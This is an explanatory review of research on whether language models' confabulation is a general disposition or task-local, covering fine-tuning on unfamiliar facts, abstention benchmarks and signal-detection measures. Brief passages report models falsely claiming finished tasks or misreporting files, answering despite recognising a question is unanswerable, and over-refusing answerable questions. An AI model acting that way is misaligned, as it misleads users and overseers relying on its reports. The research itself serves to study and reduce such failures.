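# Is confabulation a general disposition or a task-local behavior in language models?

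## What is confabulation, and what would make it a general disposition?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It confabulates when it lacks a piece of information and presents an invented one as fact. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, for the early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder, which does not exist. The model listed unexplained headaches, facial pain, and numbness or weakness in the arms or legs.

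The model could have replied that it did not recognize the name, and language models do sometimes reply that way. It is an open question whether one broad tendency determines which reply a model gives, whether the subject is diseases, court rulings or airports, or whether the model has a separate habit for each kind of question. The answer matters for training. If there is a single tendency, teaching a model to admit ignorance about medicine should also make it more candid about law, and rewarding guesses in one subject should lead to more guessing in others. If the habits are separate, each has to be corrected separately.

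### Hallucination, lying and plain mistakes

The term "confabulation" comes from psychiatry, where it describes the false accounts with which some patients fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive anyone. *Confabulation* (2024) argues that the term is preferable to "hallucination" because it does not imply that a model perceives anything. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, which causes confusion because "hallucination" has a much broader meaning.

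Hallucination is any false or unsupported output. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) includes both conflicts with real-world facts and conflicts with the user's request, a supplied text or the answer's own logic. In one of its examples, a model confabulates that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. In another, a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3, a reasoning error that no missing fact explains.

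Confabulation also differs from lying because a confabulating model has no settled answer to contradict. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made so that the listener will accept it. They infer what a model "believes" by asking it about the matter several times in neutral terms, then compare those replies with what it says under pressure to mislead. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also distinguishes lying from confabulation, though it counts every wrong answer to a simple factual question as a hallucination.

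The hardest distinction to draw is between a model lacking knowledge and failing to use knowledge it has. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) had models answer each question six times. They counted a question as unknown if the model never got it right and known if it always did, and they set aside the rest. They then changed the prompt, sometimes only by adding a request for truthful answers, and the models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. An instruction to be precise and factual corrected between 9% and 51% of those errors, depending on the model and the setting, but never much more than 3% of the errors on unknown questions, since an instruction cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

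Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) build their definition on the same idea in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They reword a question many times (about ten versions were enough) and vary the instructions. If any version brings out the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. Further rewordings can only move errors out of the confabulation group, so the measured rate is an upper limit on how often the model cannot reach the right answer.

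Their most useful result for this question is that one added instruction sharply reduced confabulation. When the instructions asked only for an answer, confabulations made up 36% of the wrong answers from two mid-sized models. When an added instruction invited the models to say "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, because on most of those questions the models now expressed uncertainty at least once. Their knowledge had not changed, so in most cases they could have expressed uncertainty instead of confabulating. This raises the question of what determines which they do.

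### Where a model learns to answer or to decline

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and picks up most of its factual knowledge. At this point the model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example questions and answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

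Both later stages can teach a model, even unintentionally, what to do when it doesn't know the answer. A fine-tuning set that answers every question confidently gives the model no examples of declining to answer. Some of those answers may also state unfamiliar facts, which the model could not produce before fine-tuning under any prompt. And when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing has the higher expected score.

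Researchers mostly study these effects with closed-book question answering, in which the model answers factual questions without documents or a search engine. Kim and colleagues point out that the answers can then come only from the model's stored knowledge and are easy to check.

Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly to include refusals of harmful requests, which have little to do with confabulation. It also describes partial abstention, where a model says that it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. Measured rates depend on how evaluators count such replies. Over-refusal, the opposite fault to confabulation, is abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly.

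### Two hypotheses and a third between them

One hypothesis is that confabulation is a general disposition, a single tendency that operates across many domains, so that changing it in one changes it in the others. The rival hypothesis is that it is a task-local behavior, a response pattern tied to the questions, wording or format the model was trained on.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for always answering geography questions, and then tests it on medical questions that it cannot answer. If confabulation is a general disposition, the model should invent more medical answers than it did before the training. Likewise, a model trained to say "I don't know" about geography should say it more often in response to medical questions. If the behavior is task-local, the medical answers should stay about as they were, and any effect should fade as the test questions become less similar to the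 training questions. A model that already answered every medical question before the training could not answer more of them afterward, so finding no increase in that case would not be evidence for either view.

A third, intermediate possibility is that a model might have one general estimate of its own knowledge but learn separate rules for acting on it. Psychologists similarly distinguish monitoring, which is judging how well one is doing, from control, which is using that judgment to choose what to do. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *Metacognition in LLMs*. When they reviewed the field in July 2026, they knew of no work on whether a single global mechanism or separate domain-specific processes govern such self-monitoring.

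Some evidence suggests that whether a model recognizes it can answer a question doesn't always determine whether it answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models appear to use separate mechanisms to register whether they know a person or thing and to retrieve facts about it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often show signs in their working that they recognize a question has no answer, but then answer it anyway.

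On this intermediate view, as on the task-local one, training on geography need not change what a model does with medicine. The two views differ on whether the model has an internal signal of what it knows that is shared across subjects. If it does, a measure of confidence that works for geography should also separate known from unknown in medicine, even while that signal doesn't affect the model's medical answers. A few medical examples of abstention might then be enough for the model to start using the signal in medicine. If nothing is shared, the model would have to learn from scratch which medical questions it can answer.

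In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well the confidence of four small models, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to their own words, predicted whether their answers were right. For every model, confidence was least informative in science and technology. Liu and colleagues treat this work as early evidence that the ability is domain-specific. But a single general ability could also work poorly in one area, and that explanation fits the four models' shared weakness at least as well.

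### How far does an effect have to travel?

Transfer is an effect of training that appears on tasks or domains absent from the training data. It comes in degrees, so "it generalized" can mean very different things. Suppose training has changed how a model handles questions about the birth years of obscure people, asked and answered in one line.

| Distance from training | Example of a test |
|---|---|
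| New questions of the same type | Birth years of other people |
| A new type of fact | Birthplaces, or the lengths of rivers |
| A new task format | A short biography, or multiple choice |
| A new domain | Drug interactions, court rulings |
| A different kind of behavior | Flattering a user, hiding a mistake in computer code |

Every hypothesis predicts a change in the top row, because a model that shows no change there has only memorized its training examples. The general and task-local accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for the new domain. An effect in the bottom row would be more surprising, because it would suggest that the training had altered a persona trait, a stable feature of the character the model presents across unrelated conversations. This happens in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behavior.

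The rows are ordered for convenience, and real models may not follow that order. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained two models to state their confidence in answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia. The improvement carried over to medicine and law, though it was smaller there. It did not carry over reliably to a second task, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. Training on that choice did not reliably improve stated confidence either. In this study, changing the task format limited transfer more than changing the subject did. Fabrication might behave differently from stated confidence, but the result is a good reason to distrust any experiment that changes subject and format together.

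### Three things that one score hides

A rise in wrong answers can have at least three causes. The model may have lost knowledge. Its willingness to answer may have grown, so that it answers more often whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. Or its discrimination, the ability to separate questions it can answer from those it cannot, may have declined.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 factual questions. It answers those correctly, abstains on 30 of the others and fabricates answers to the remaining 10. Three copies of the model then receive different training. Model A forgets 10 facts and answers those questions wrongly. Model B keeps its knowledge but stops abstaining, so it fabricates 40 answers. Model C abstains on all 40 questions whose answers it doesn't know, and also on 20 that it could answer correctly.

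| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 14% |
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 29% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 0% |

A looks harmed and B looks unchanged if we measure only accuracy, even though B invents four times as many answers as before. C has the lowest accuracy but invents nothing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) makes a related criticism of hallucination research, that checking only whether a response is correct cannot distinguish a confident error from one expressed with suitable doubt.

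Counting wrong answers instead of right ones exposes B, but it also groups A with B. A still answers 70 questions, as many as the original, and it treats the 40 questions it never could answer just as it did before. Its ten new errors are, strictly speaking, confabulations, since it no longer has the facts, but they are poor evidence of a new habit. A cleaner test uses questions that the model could not answer before training. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to find them. One is to assume that every model knows what is in Wikipedia, as some benchmarks do, which is risky because models do not retain everything they read. The other is to sample several answers from the particular model and see how often it is right.

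B and C may be more alike than they look in the table. Ranked by the original model's confidence, the 100 questions might have 40 known ones at the top, then 20 known and 10 unknown ones mixed together, then 30 unknown ones at the bottom. The original answers the top 70, B answers all 100, and C answers only the top 40. All three could have the same ranking, and so the same discrimination, but different cutoffs. A model that had lost its discrimination would have a scrambled ranking. If it still answered 70 questions but picked them at random, it would on average get 42 right, fabricate 28 answers and refuse 18 questions that it knew.

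Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives these two quantities a standard form. Let H be the share of answerable questions that the model answers, F the share of unanswerable ones that it answers anyway, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The sensitivity d′ measures discrimination. The criterion c marks the cutoff, and a higher value means a model more reluctant to answer. (When H is exactly 1, as in the original model, z(H) is infinite. Researchers can then use the AUROC, the chance that a random known question gets more confidence than a random unknown one. For the ranking above it is about 0.96, if the order within the mixed group is random.)

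Real models differ in this way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a test of whether a model knows when to call a software tool. Two models scored 0.65 and 0.64, yet one rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32 between two generations of DeepSeek models, while the criterion shifted clearly toward acting.

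A general disposition to confabulate would be, above all, a shared cutoff. Lost knowledge is different, even when the loss spreads. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on facts absent from pre-training raised the risk of hallucination, but we cannot tell from an error count alone whether the resulting models resemble A or B.

The cutoff also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved the cutoff in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer whatever they were told. A comparison of willingness before and after training therefore needs identical prompts.

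Even then, two tests of generality can disagree. Dong and colleagues found that a model's criterion on their own questions, about using tools on physical objects, barely predicted its criterion on three of four other benchmarks, which suggests that the criterion is local. Yet when they trained four models to be readier to act on those same questions, the models also became readier to act on six other benchmarks, in all 23 pairs of model and benchmark that they scored. Part of the shift was a preference for the word "Yes", but some of it remained on benchmarks that didn't have that answer. The work concerns decisions to act, so it doesn't establish whether invented facts follow the same pattern. It does show that training can shift a model's criterion in the same direction across tasks, even when its criterion on one task barely predicts its criterion on another.

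## Do models that confabulate on one kind of question do so on others?

If confabulation is a general disposition, models that fabricate more than others about medicine should also fabricate more about law, just as a talkative person talks more than others both at work and at dinner. Researchers can check this without training any models, by giving many models several sets of questions and comparing how often each model invents answers on each set.

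### What a correlation between tests can show

If models that confabulate more on one kind of question also do so on others, the cause could be differences in size, knowledge or training, any of which could affect both rates at once. For example, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that, across 14 models, those that wrote more accurate descriptions of people and things in Chinese were also better at marking the false passages in other texts. The correlation was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The suggested explanation is that both tasks draw on the same facts stored in memory.

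If researchers can measure a suspected common cause, they can subtract it. Let A and B be two tests of fabrication and C a measure of general capability. The correlation that remains between A and B once C is held fixed is

$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}.$$

If two tests correlate at 0.7 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with capability, the correlation between the tests falls to 0.17 after controlling for capability. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) applies this kind of correction to models' ranks. It measures capability by a model's score on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, when the model has one.

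Training recipes are harder to control for. A developer who writes "I don't know" examples for both medicine and law will get a model with low confabulation rates in both, even if the model learned the two behaviors separately. Models from one developer are also not independent cases. *HalluScore* (2026) compared which questions models got wrong and found a 61.6% overlap between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, both from Anthropic. Twenty models from five companies therefore provide less evidence than twenty independent models would.

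A correlation between models' confabulation rates on different kinds of questions makes a general disposition more plausible but cannot establish one. A ranking of models that changes from test to test is stronger evidence against a general disposition, provided that the rates are not all close to 0% or 100%.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Differences in knowledge matter much less when no model can know the answer. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) therefore tests models on 62,411 nonexistent concepts in 17 categories.

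The researchers made new terms by splicing two real words and substituting the result for a word in a real term. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For named things such as events and places, they added a distinctive word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and removed the 31,001 of 109,573 candidates that appeared in it. A later web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as possibly real, but removing those terms barely changed the results.

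The questions were about whether the thing exists, what it means, and when and where it arose. A second model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and all other replies counted as hallucinations. Jung and Gonen ran the full set on six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and parts of it on 17 others, including four of Google's Gemini models. The table gives the six models' rates for questions about meaning in four of the categories.

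| Model | Medical terms | Legal terms | Festivals | Historical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% | 88% | 95% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 55% | 79% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 38% | 20% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 14% | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11% | 17% | 33% | 14% |

In all 17 categories, Gemma 3 has the highest fabrication rate and Mistral the second highest, as expected if confabulation is a general disposition. The ranking of the other four models varies by category. Llama fabricates more than either Qwen model in every category of terms, but it has the lowest rate of all six models in half of the categories of named things. For festivals, Llama invents an answer 5% of the time, compared with 33% for Qwen 3, but for medical terms its rate is more than twice Qwen 3's.

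A single correlation would hide this. The correlation between the models' average rates on terms and on named things is 0.97, but it drops to 0.42 without Gemma 3 and Mistral, and the remaining four models are too few to say whether even that weaker correlation is real. This suggests that some models answer so readily that they confabulate in every category, while among more cautious models the category matters at least as much as the model. We can't tell from these figures whether Gemma 3 has one strong tendency or many similar habits from one training recipe.

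They do suggest that much of the difference is in how willing the models are to answer. Llama and the two Qwen models, which abstain most on invented concepts, also tend to abstain more on common, real ones. In signal detection terms, part of their advantage comes from a stricter cutoff rather than better discrimination between real and invented concepts.

Users rarely ask about things that do not exist, so testing models on nonexistent concepts is useful mainly if it predicts their behavior on real but obscure ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on nonexistent concepts with rates on rare concepts, which occur at most 15 times in the document collection, and common ones, which occur at least 500 times. They did this in 64 settings, combining eight models, four kinds of question, and two sets of concepts (terms and named things). Rates on nonexistent concepts correlated at 0.78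 with rates on rare ones, but only at 0.31 with rates on common ones. When the models abstained, they also showed a similar mix of admitting ignorance, suspecting a typing error and asking for context on nonexistent and rare concepts.

The 0.78 comes from 64 settings, not 64 models, and part of the agreement may come from question wordings that encourage models to abstain more in both groups. For rare concepts, the judge recorded whether the model answered, not whether the answer was true. The test therefore predicts how willing a model is to answer questions about obscure subjects, which is close to a fabrication rate only where the model knows little about them.

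### The same model, asked differently

Language models' fabrication rates can vary widely with the form of the question, even when the subject stays the same, unlike a strong personality trait, which a person shows in most situations. In Jung and Gonen's main test, the six models treated an invented concept as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Asking what a concept means presupposes that it exists.

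The wording of a question can also reverse how models rank. When asked whether invented terms existed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason only briefly, was wrong 4% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 14% of the time. When asked where the same terms came from, GPT-OSS-20B fabricated an answer 73% of the time and Llama did so 4% of the time. Similarly, no model leads on every dataset in AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that call for abstention.

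Whether a model confabulates or declines to answer can also depend on the dates a question concerns. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 488 concerned events after the model's training data ended, and 153 concerned obscure older facts, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor. The model declined 147 questions, all about the later events. It declined none of the obscure older questions and got about 102 of them wrong.

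Of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 63% of the recent ones and 100% of the obscure older ones. Both groups covered the same four subjects. But nearly all the recent questions named a year, and Kazei concludes that this cue, rather than the model's own uncertainty, triggers refusal. Many of the recent questions also came from files written to elicit refusals, so the 63% is not a typical rate, though that doesn't explain why the model never declined an obscure older question.

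How often a model confabulates also depends on the type of fact. For some relations, such as that between a thing and one of its attributes, a single linear formula approximately maps a model's internal representation of the subject to that of the answer. The model may then be able to produce a plausible answer even for a subject that was not in its training data. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested 15 relations in four models and found that the better a relation fitted such a formula, the more often the models fabricated an answer instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Confabulation therefore varied with the relation, but the pattern was the same in all four models.

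*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines what models' inventions are like as well as how often they occur. It borrows Kopelman's 1987 distinction between two forms of confabulation in patients with Korsakoff syndrome or Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked ones are shorter wrong answers to direct questions.

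The study replaces Kopelman's clinical observations with three measures:

- **Confidence of delivery:** the entropy of the model's word choices, which is low when the model strongly favors one continuation.
- **Elaboration:** a ratio that stands in for how much supporting story surrounds the answer.
- **Failed self-monitoring:** the gap between the confidence that the model reports and its actual confidence.

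Together these sort replies into six categories. On 50 hand-labeled examples, agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The test used 200 replies to trivia questions from one small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with and without written-out reasoning. Without reasoning, the model refused 69% of the time and got 3% right. With reasoning, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but it confabulated in 66% of its replies, 29% in the spontaneous style and 37% in the provoked style.

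The experiment used a single model and a single kind of task, so it can't show whether a model that confabulates elaborately about trivia does the same about medicine. It therefore doesn't establish that a model has a stable character, despite the paper's title. All the replies also answered direct questions, so "spontaneous" describes the style of the inventions, not the circumstances in which they arose. The experiment does show that switching on reasoning can make a model that mostly refuses to answer invent answers most of the time.

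More reasoning does not always increase fabrication. In Jung and Gonen's test, GPT-OSS-20B fabricated less at medium effort than at low effort, though many of its longer runs ended before it reached an answer.

### Current models, domain by domain

The largest models have mostly taken a different kind of test, one with real questions and a penalty for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then

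$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right, so it measures fabrication per unknown question, apart from errors that rewording the question would have corrected. Dividing i by the total number of questions gives fabrication per question asked. The difference between the two is large in current models.

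| Model and date of result | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | at least 45% | at most 2.3% | 4.2% |

The figures for Fable 5.1 are calculated from its accuracy and index on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, in the last row, come from *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) and are not strictly comparable with the others because they are for a newer version of the test.

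Claude 4.5 Haiku and Fable 5.1 gave about the same number of false answers per hundred questions. Fable 5.1 had far fewer questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it guessed on most of them, whereas Haiku abstained on most of its own. The last column is therefore the one to compare when asking whether confabulation is a general disposition.

General ability does not explain the differences in hallucination rates. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* quoted rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models were four points apart on Artificial Analysis' index of overall intelligence. On the September leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

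In 2025, the models' ranking on the index changed from one domain to the next. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science.

These shifts are weaker evidence for local habits than they appear, because the index also depends on how much a model knows. Suppose that, in every domain, a model gives wrong answers to half of the questions it doesn't know and declines to answer the rest. If it knows 60% of the law questions and 30% of the health questions, it scores 40 in law and −5 in health, even though its tendency to fabricate is the same in both. Artificial Analysis still uses the index for its domain breakdowns, so its domain charts cannot show whether models rank in the same order by fabrication rate across domains.

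Jung and Gonen avoid this problem by asking about invented concepts, and their results suggest that the ranking of Google's models changes somewhat with the kind of concept. When asked what invented terms meant, Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated answers 33% of the time and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash 37%. For invented events, works and places, Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated answers 32% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 19%. These are two broad kinds of concept, so the results don't show whether the ranking also changes between subjects such as medicine and law.

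One kind of fabrication can also increase while another decreases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of the same model. On the public questions from AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. But in an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations per model, it was less likely than earlier models to misreport the contents of files and messages, or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

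A single disposition to make things up would usually raise or lower all of these rates together. But misreporting a file is not strictly confabulation, because the model had the information in front of it. Anthropic may also have trained specifically against false reports of finished work, which could have lowered the rate of those reports regardless of the model's underlying tendency.

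## Does learning unfamiliar facts cause errors on unrelated questions?

Researchers train copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect, which gives better evidence about the causes of confabulation than comparing finished models does. One long-standing question they can test this way is whether training a model on correct answers it did not already know makes it less reliable.

### The conjecture

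In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up. The Decoder reported two of his examples. In the first, a fine-tuning set pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this fact in pre-training, the example teaches it to report what it has stored. The second example is a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the film wasn't in the model's earlier training data, training on the answer "Solo" teaches it to produce a title without any basis. People who write training examples can't easily avoid this because they don't know which facts the model has stored.

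Gao (2021) had already made a more general argument about imitation in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*. A model that imitates a better-informed person copies that person's confidence but has to guess the information that only the person had.

Goldberg (2023) explained in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that, under Schulman's conjecture, training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to invent answers only if it generalizes from those examples to other questions. The model may instead simply memorize each question and answer, which does little harm. Readers of Goldberg's essay doubted that such generalization occurs. Some pointed out that fine-tuning usually updates all of a model's parameters, so it might just store the new fact, as pre-training does. Another noted that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the supervised models hallucinated less than the base model.

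### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To test the conjecture, researchers need to know which facts are unfamiliar to the model they are training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, identified these facts for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pre-trained. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of one-line questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", built from entries in the Wikidata knowledge base.

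For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Most likely answer, 10 tries | Sampled answers, 160 tries | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
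| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The Unknown label seems accurate. Even after fine-tuning on other questions, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

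Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on facts from 12 randomly chosen relations, or types of fact, including birthplaces, spouses, capitals and record labels. In the main experiment they varied only the proportion of Unknown facts, keeping the size of the training set and the mix of relations fixed. No person, place or thing appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pre-training.

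They trained each model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded its accuracy at the point where it did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. Developers often stop training at such a point, which is called early stopping.

Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Their fine-tuned models answered every question, so the main experiment measures a rise in errors but can't detect a rise in how often the models answer instead of abstaining.

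### The damage comes late

At early stopping, the Unknown examples had done almost no harm, and removing them from the training set hardly changed the model's accuracy. At that point the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones, which it learned much more slowly.

After 50 epochs the model had also learned the unknown answers, and the more of them the training data contained, the less accurate the model was on the test questions. Models trained for just as long on only the known examples lost very little accuracy, so the length of training was not the main cause.

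Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear model, fitted to results from every training set after every epoch:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unk}}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here |D| is the number of training examples, and N<sub>kn</sub> and N<sub>unk</sub> are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. The researchers fitted the formula separately to questions about the 12 trained relations and to questions about seven relations held out of training. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the formula accounts for.

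| Test questions | β₀ | β for known | β for unknown | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trained relations | 36.9 | 7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| 7 held-out relations | 36.2 | 3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

Suppose half of the training examples are unknown and the model has learned all of them, along with the known half. On the trained relations, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%. If the model had learned only the known half, the formula would give about 40.6%, so learning the unfamiliar half lowers accuracy by a little over 4 points. The accuracy of the real model trained on this mix fell by almost the same amount, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at the fiftieth epoch. On the held-out relations, the formula gives a drop of 1.5 points.

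These averages include many questions that the model could never answer, so they understate the loss of accuracy on well-known facts. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on Unknown facts alone, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 epochs. It fell much less, from 98.0% to 95.5%, when they trained on the dataset's natural mix of categories, about a third of which was Unknown.

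The experiment used a single model, but other models show the same effect. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained newer open models on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, peaked at 93% accuracy on well-known facts that were not in its training data, then lost about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. The accuracy of a copy trained only on known facts stayed stable.

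### From birthplaces to founders

Gekhman and colleagues used the seven held-out relations to test whether the errors spread to other types of fact. These relations cover who owns, wrote, created, performed or founded something, which company made it, and what language it was written in. The researchers dropped five other candidates as too close to the training data, including place of death, which was too similar to place of birth.

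Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on the held-out relations and by up to 14 on the trained ones. The coefficients for unknown facts differed by a similar ratio, with the held-out one a little over a third the size of the trained one. The model could answer roughly two-thirds of the questions in each test at least some of the time, so accuracy could fall by about as much in both.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that training a model on unfamiliar answers to "Where is [E1] located?" can cause errors on "Who founded [E2]?" Their results support this. They also concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers with no basis in what it knows. This is harder to establish from accuracy alone, and Kaplan and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to interference between new facts and similar stored ones.

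The held-out questions were also fairly similar to the training questions. They covered a different type of fact, but they came from the same dataset and general domain and had the same one-line format. Every training example began with the same instruction to answer the question.

### One unfamiliar type at a time

Gekhman and colleagues mixed unknown facts into all 12 relations, so their results can't show whether learning unfamiliar birthplaces causes more errors on questions about other birthplaces than on questions about, say, spouses. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the types of fact in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, with names such as Darreus Hsiao, and gave each a birth year, death year, university and major.

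They first continued pre-training an open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on short biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then used half of the 2,000 for familiar facts in fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The model had never seen the remaining 1,000 people, so any fact about them was certain to be unfamiliar.

Dang and colleagues trained a baseline model on questions about familiar people for all four types of fact. They trained four other models the same way except that, for one type, all the questions were about unfamiliar people. They then tested each model on that type, on the other three types, and on real-world questions from EntityQuestions.

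Averaged over the four models, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on the altered type, 1.5 points on the other types and 3.5 points on the real-world questions. The 3.5-point loss is substantial relative to the baseline's accuracy on the real-world questions, which was only 20%. The table gives the losses as shares of the baseline's accuracy, for this model and others.

| Model and training facts | Altered type | Other three types | Real-world questions |
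|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, invented people | 54% | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, invented people | 50% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B, invented people | 81% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, invented people | 74% | 3% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, real facts | 37% | 3% | 7% |

Larger models were not better protected, though Dang and colleagues trained the two largest more briefly and at a lower learning rate. The real-world losses are the least certain because they varied widely with the type of fact the researchers altered.

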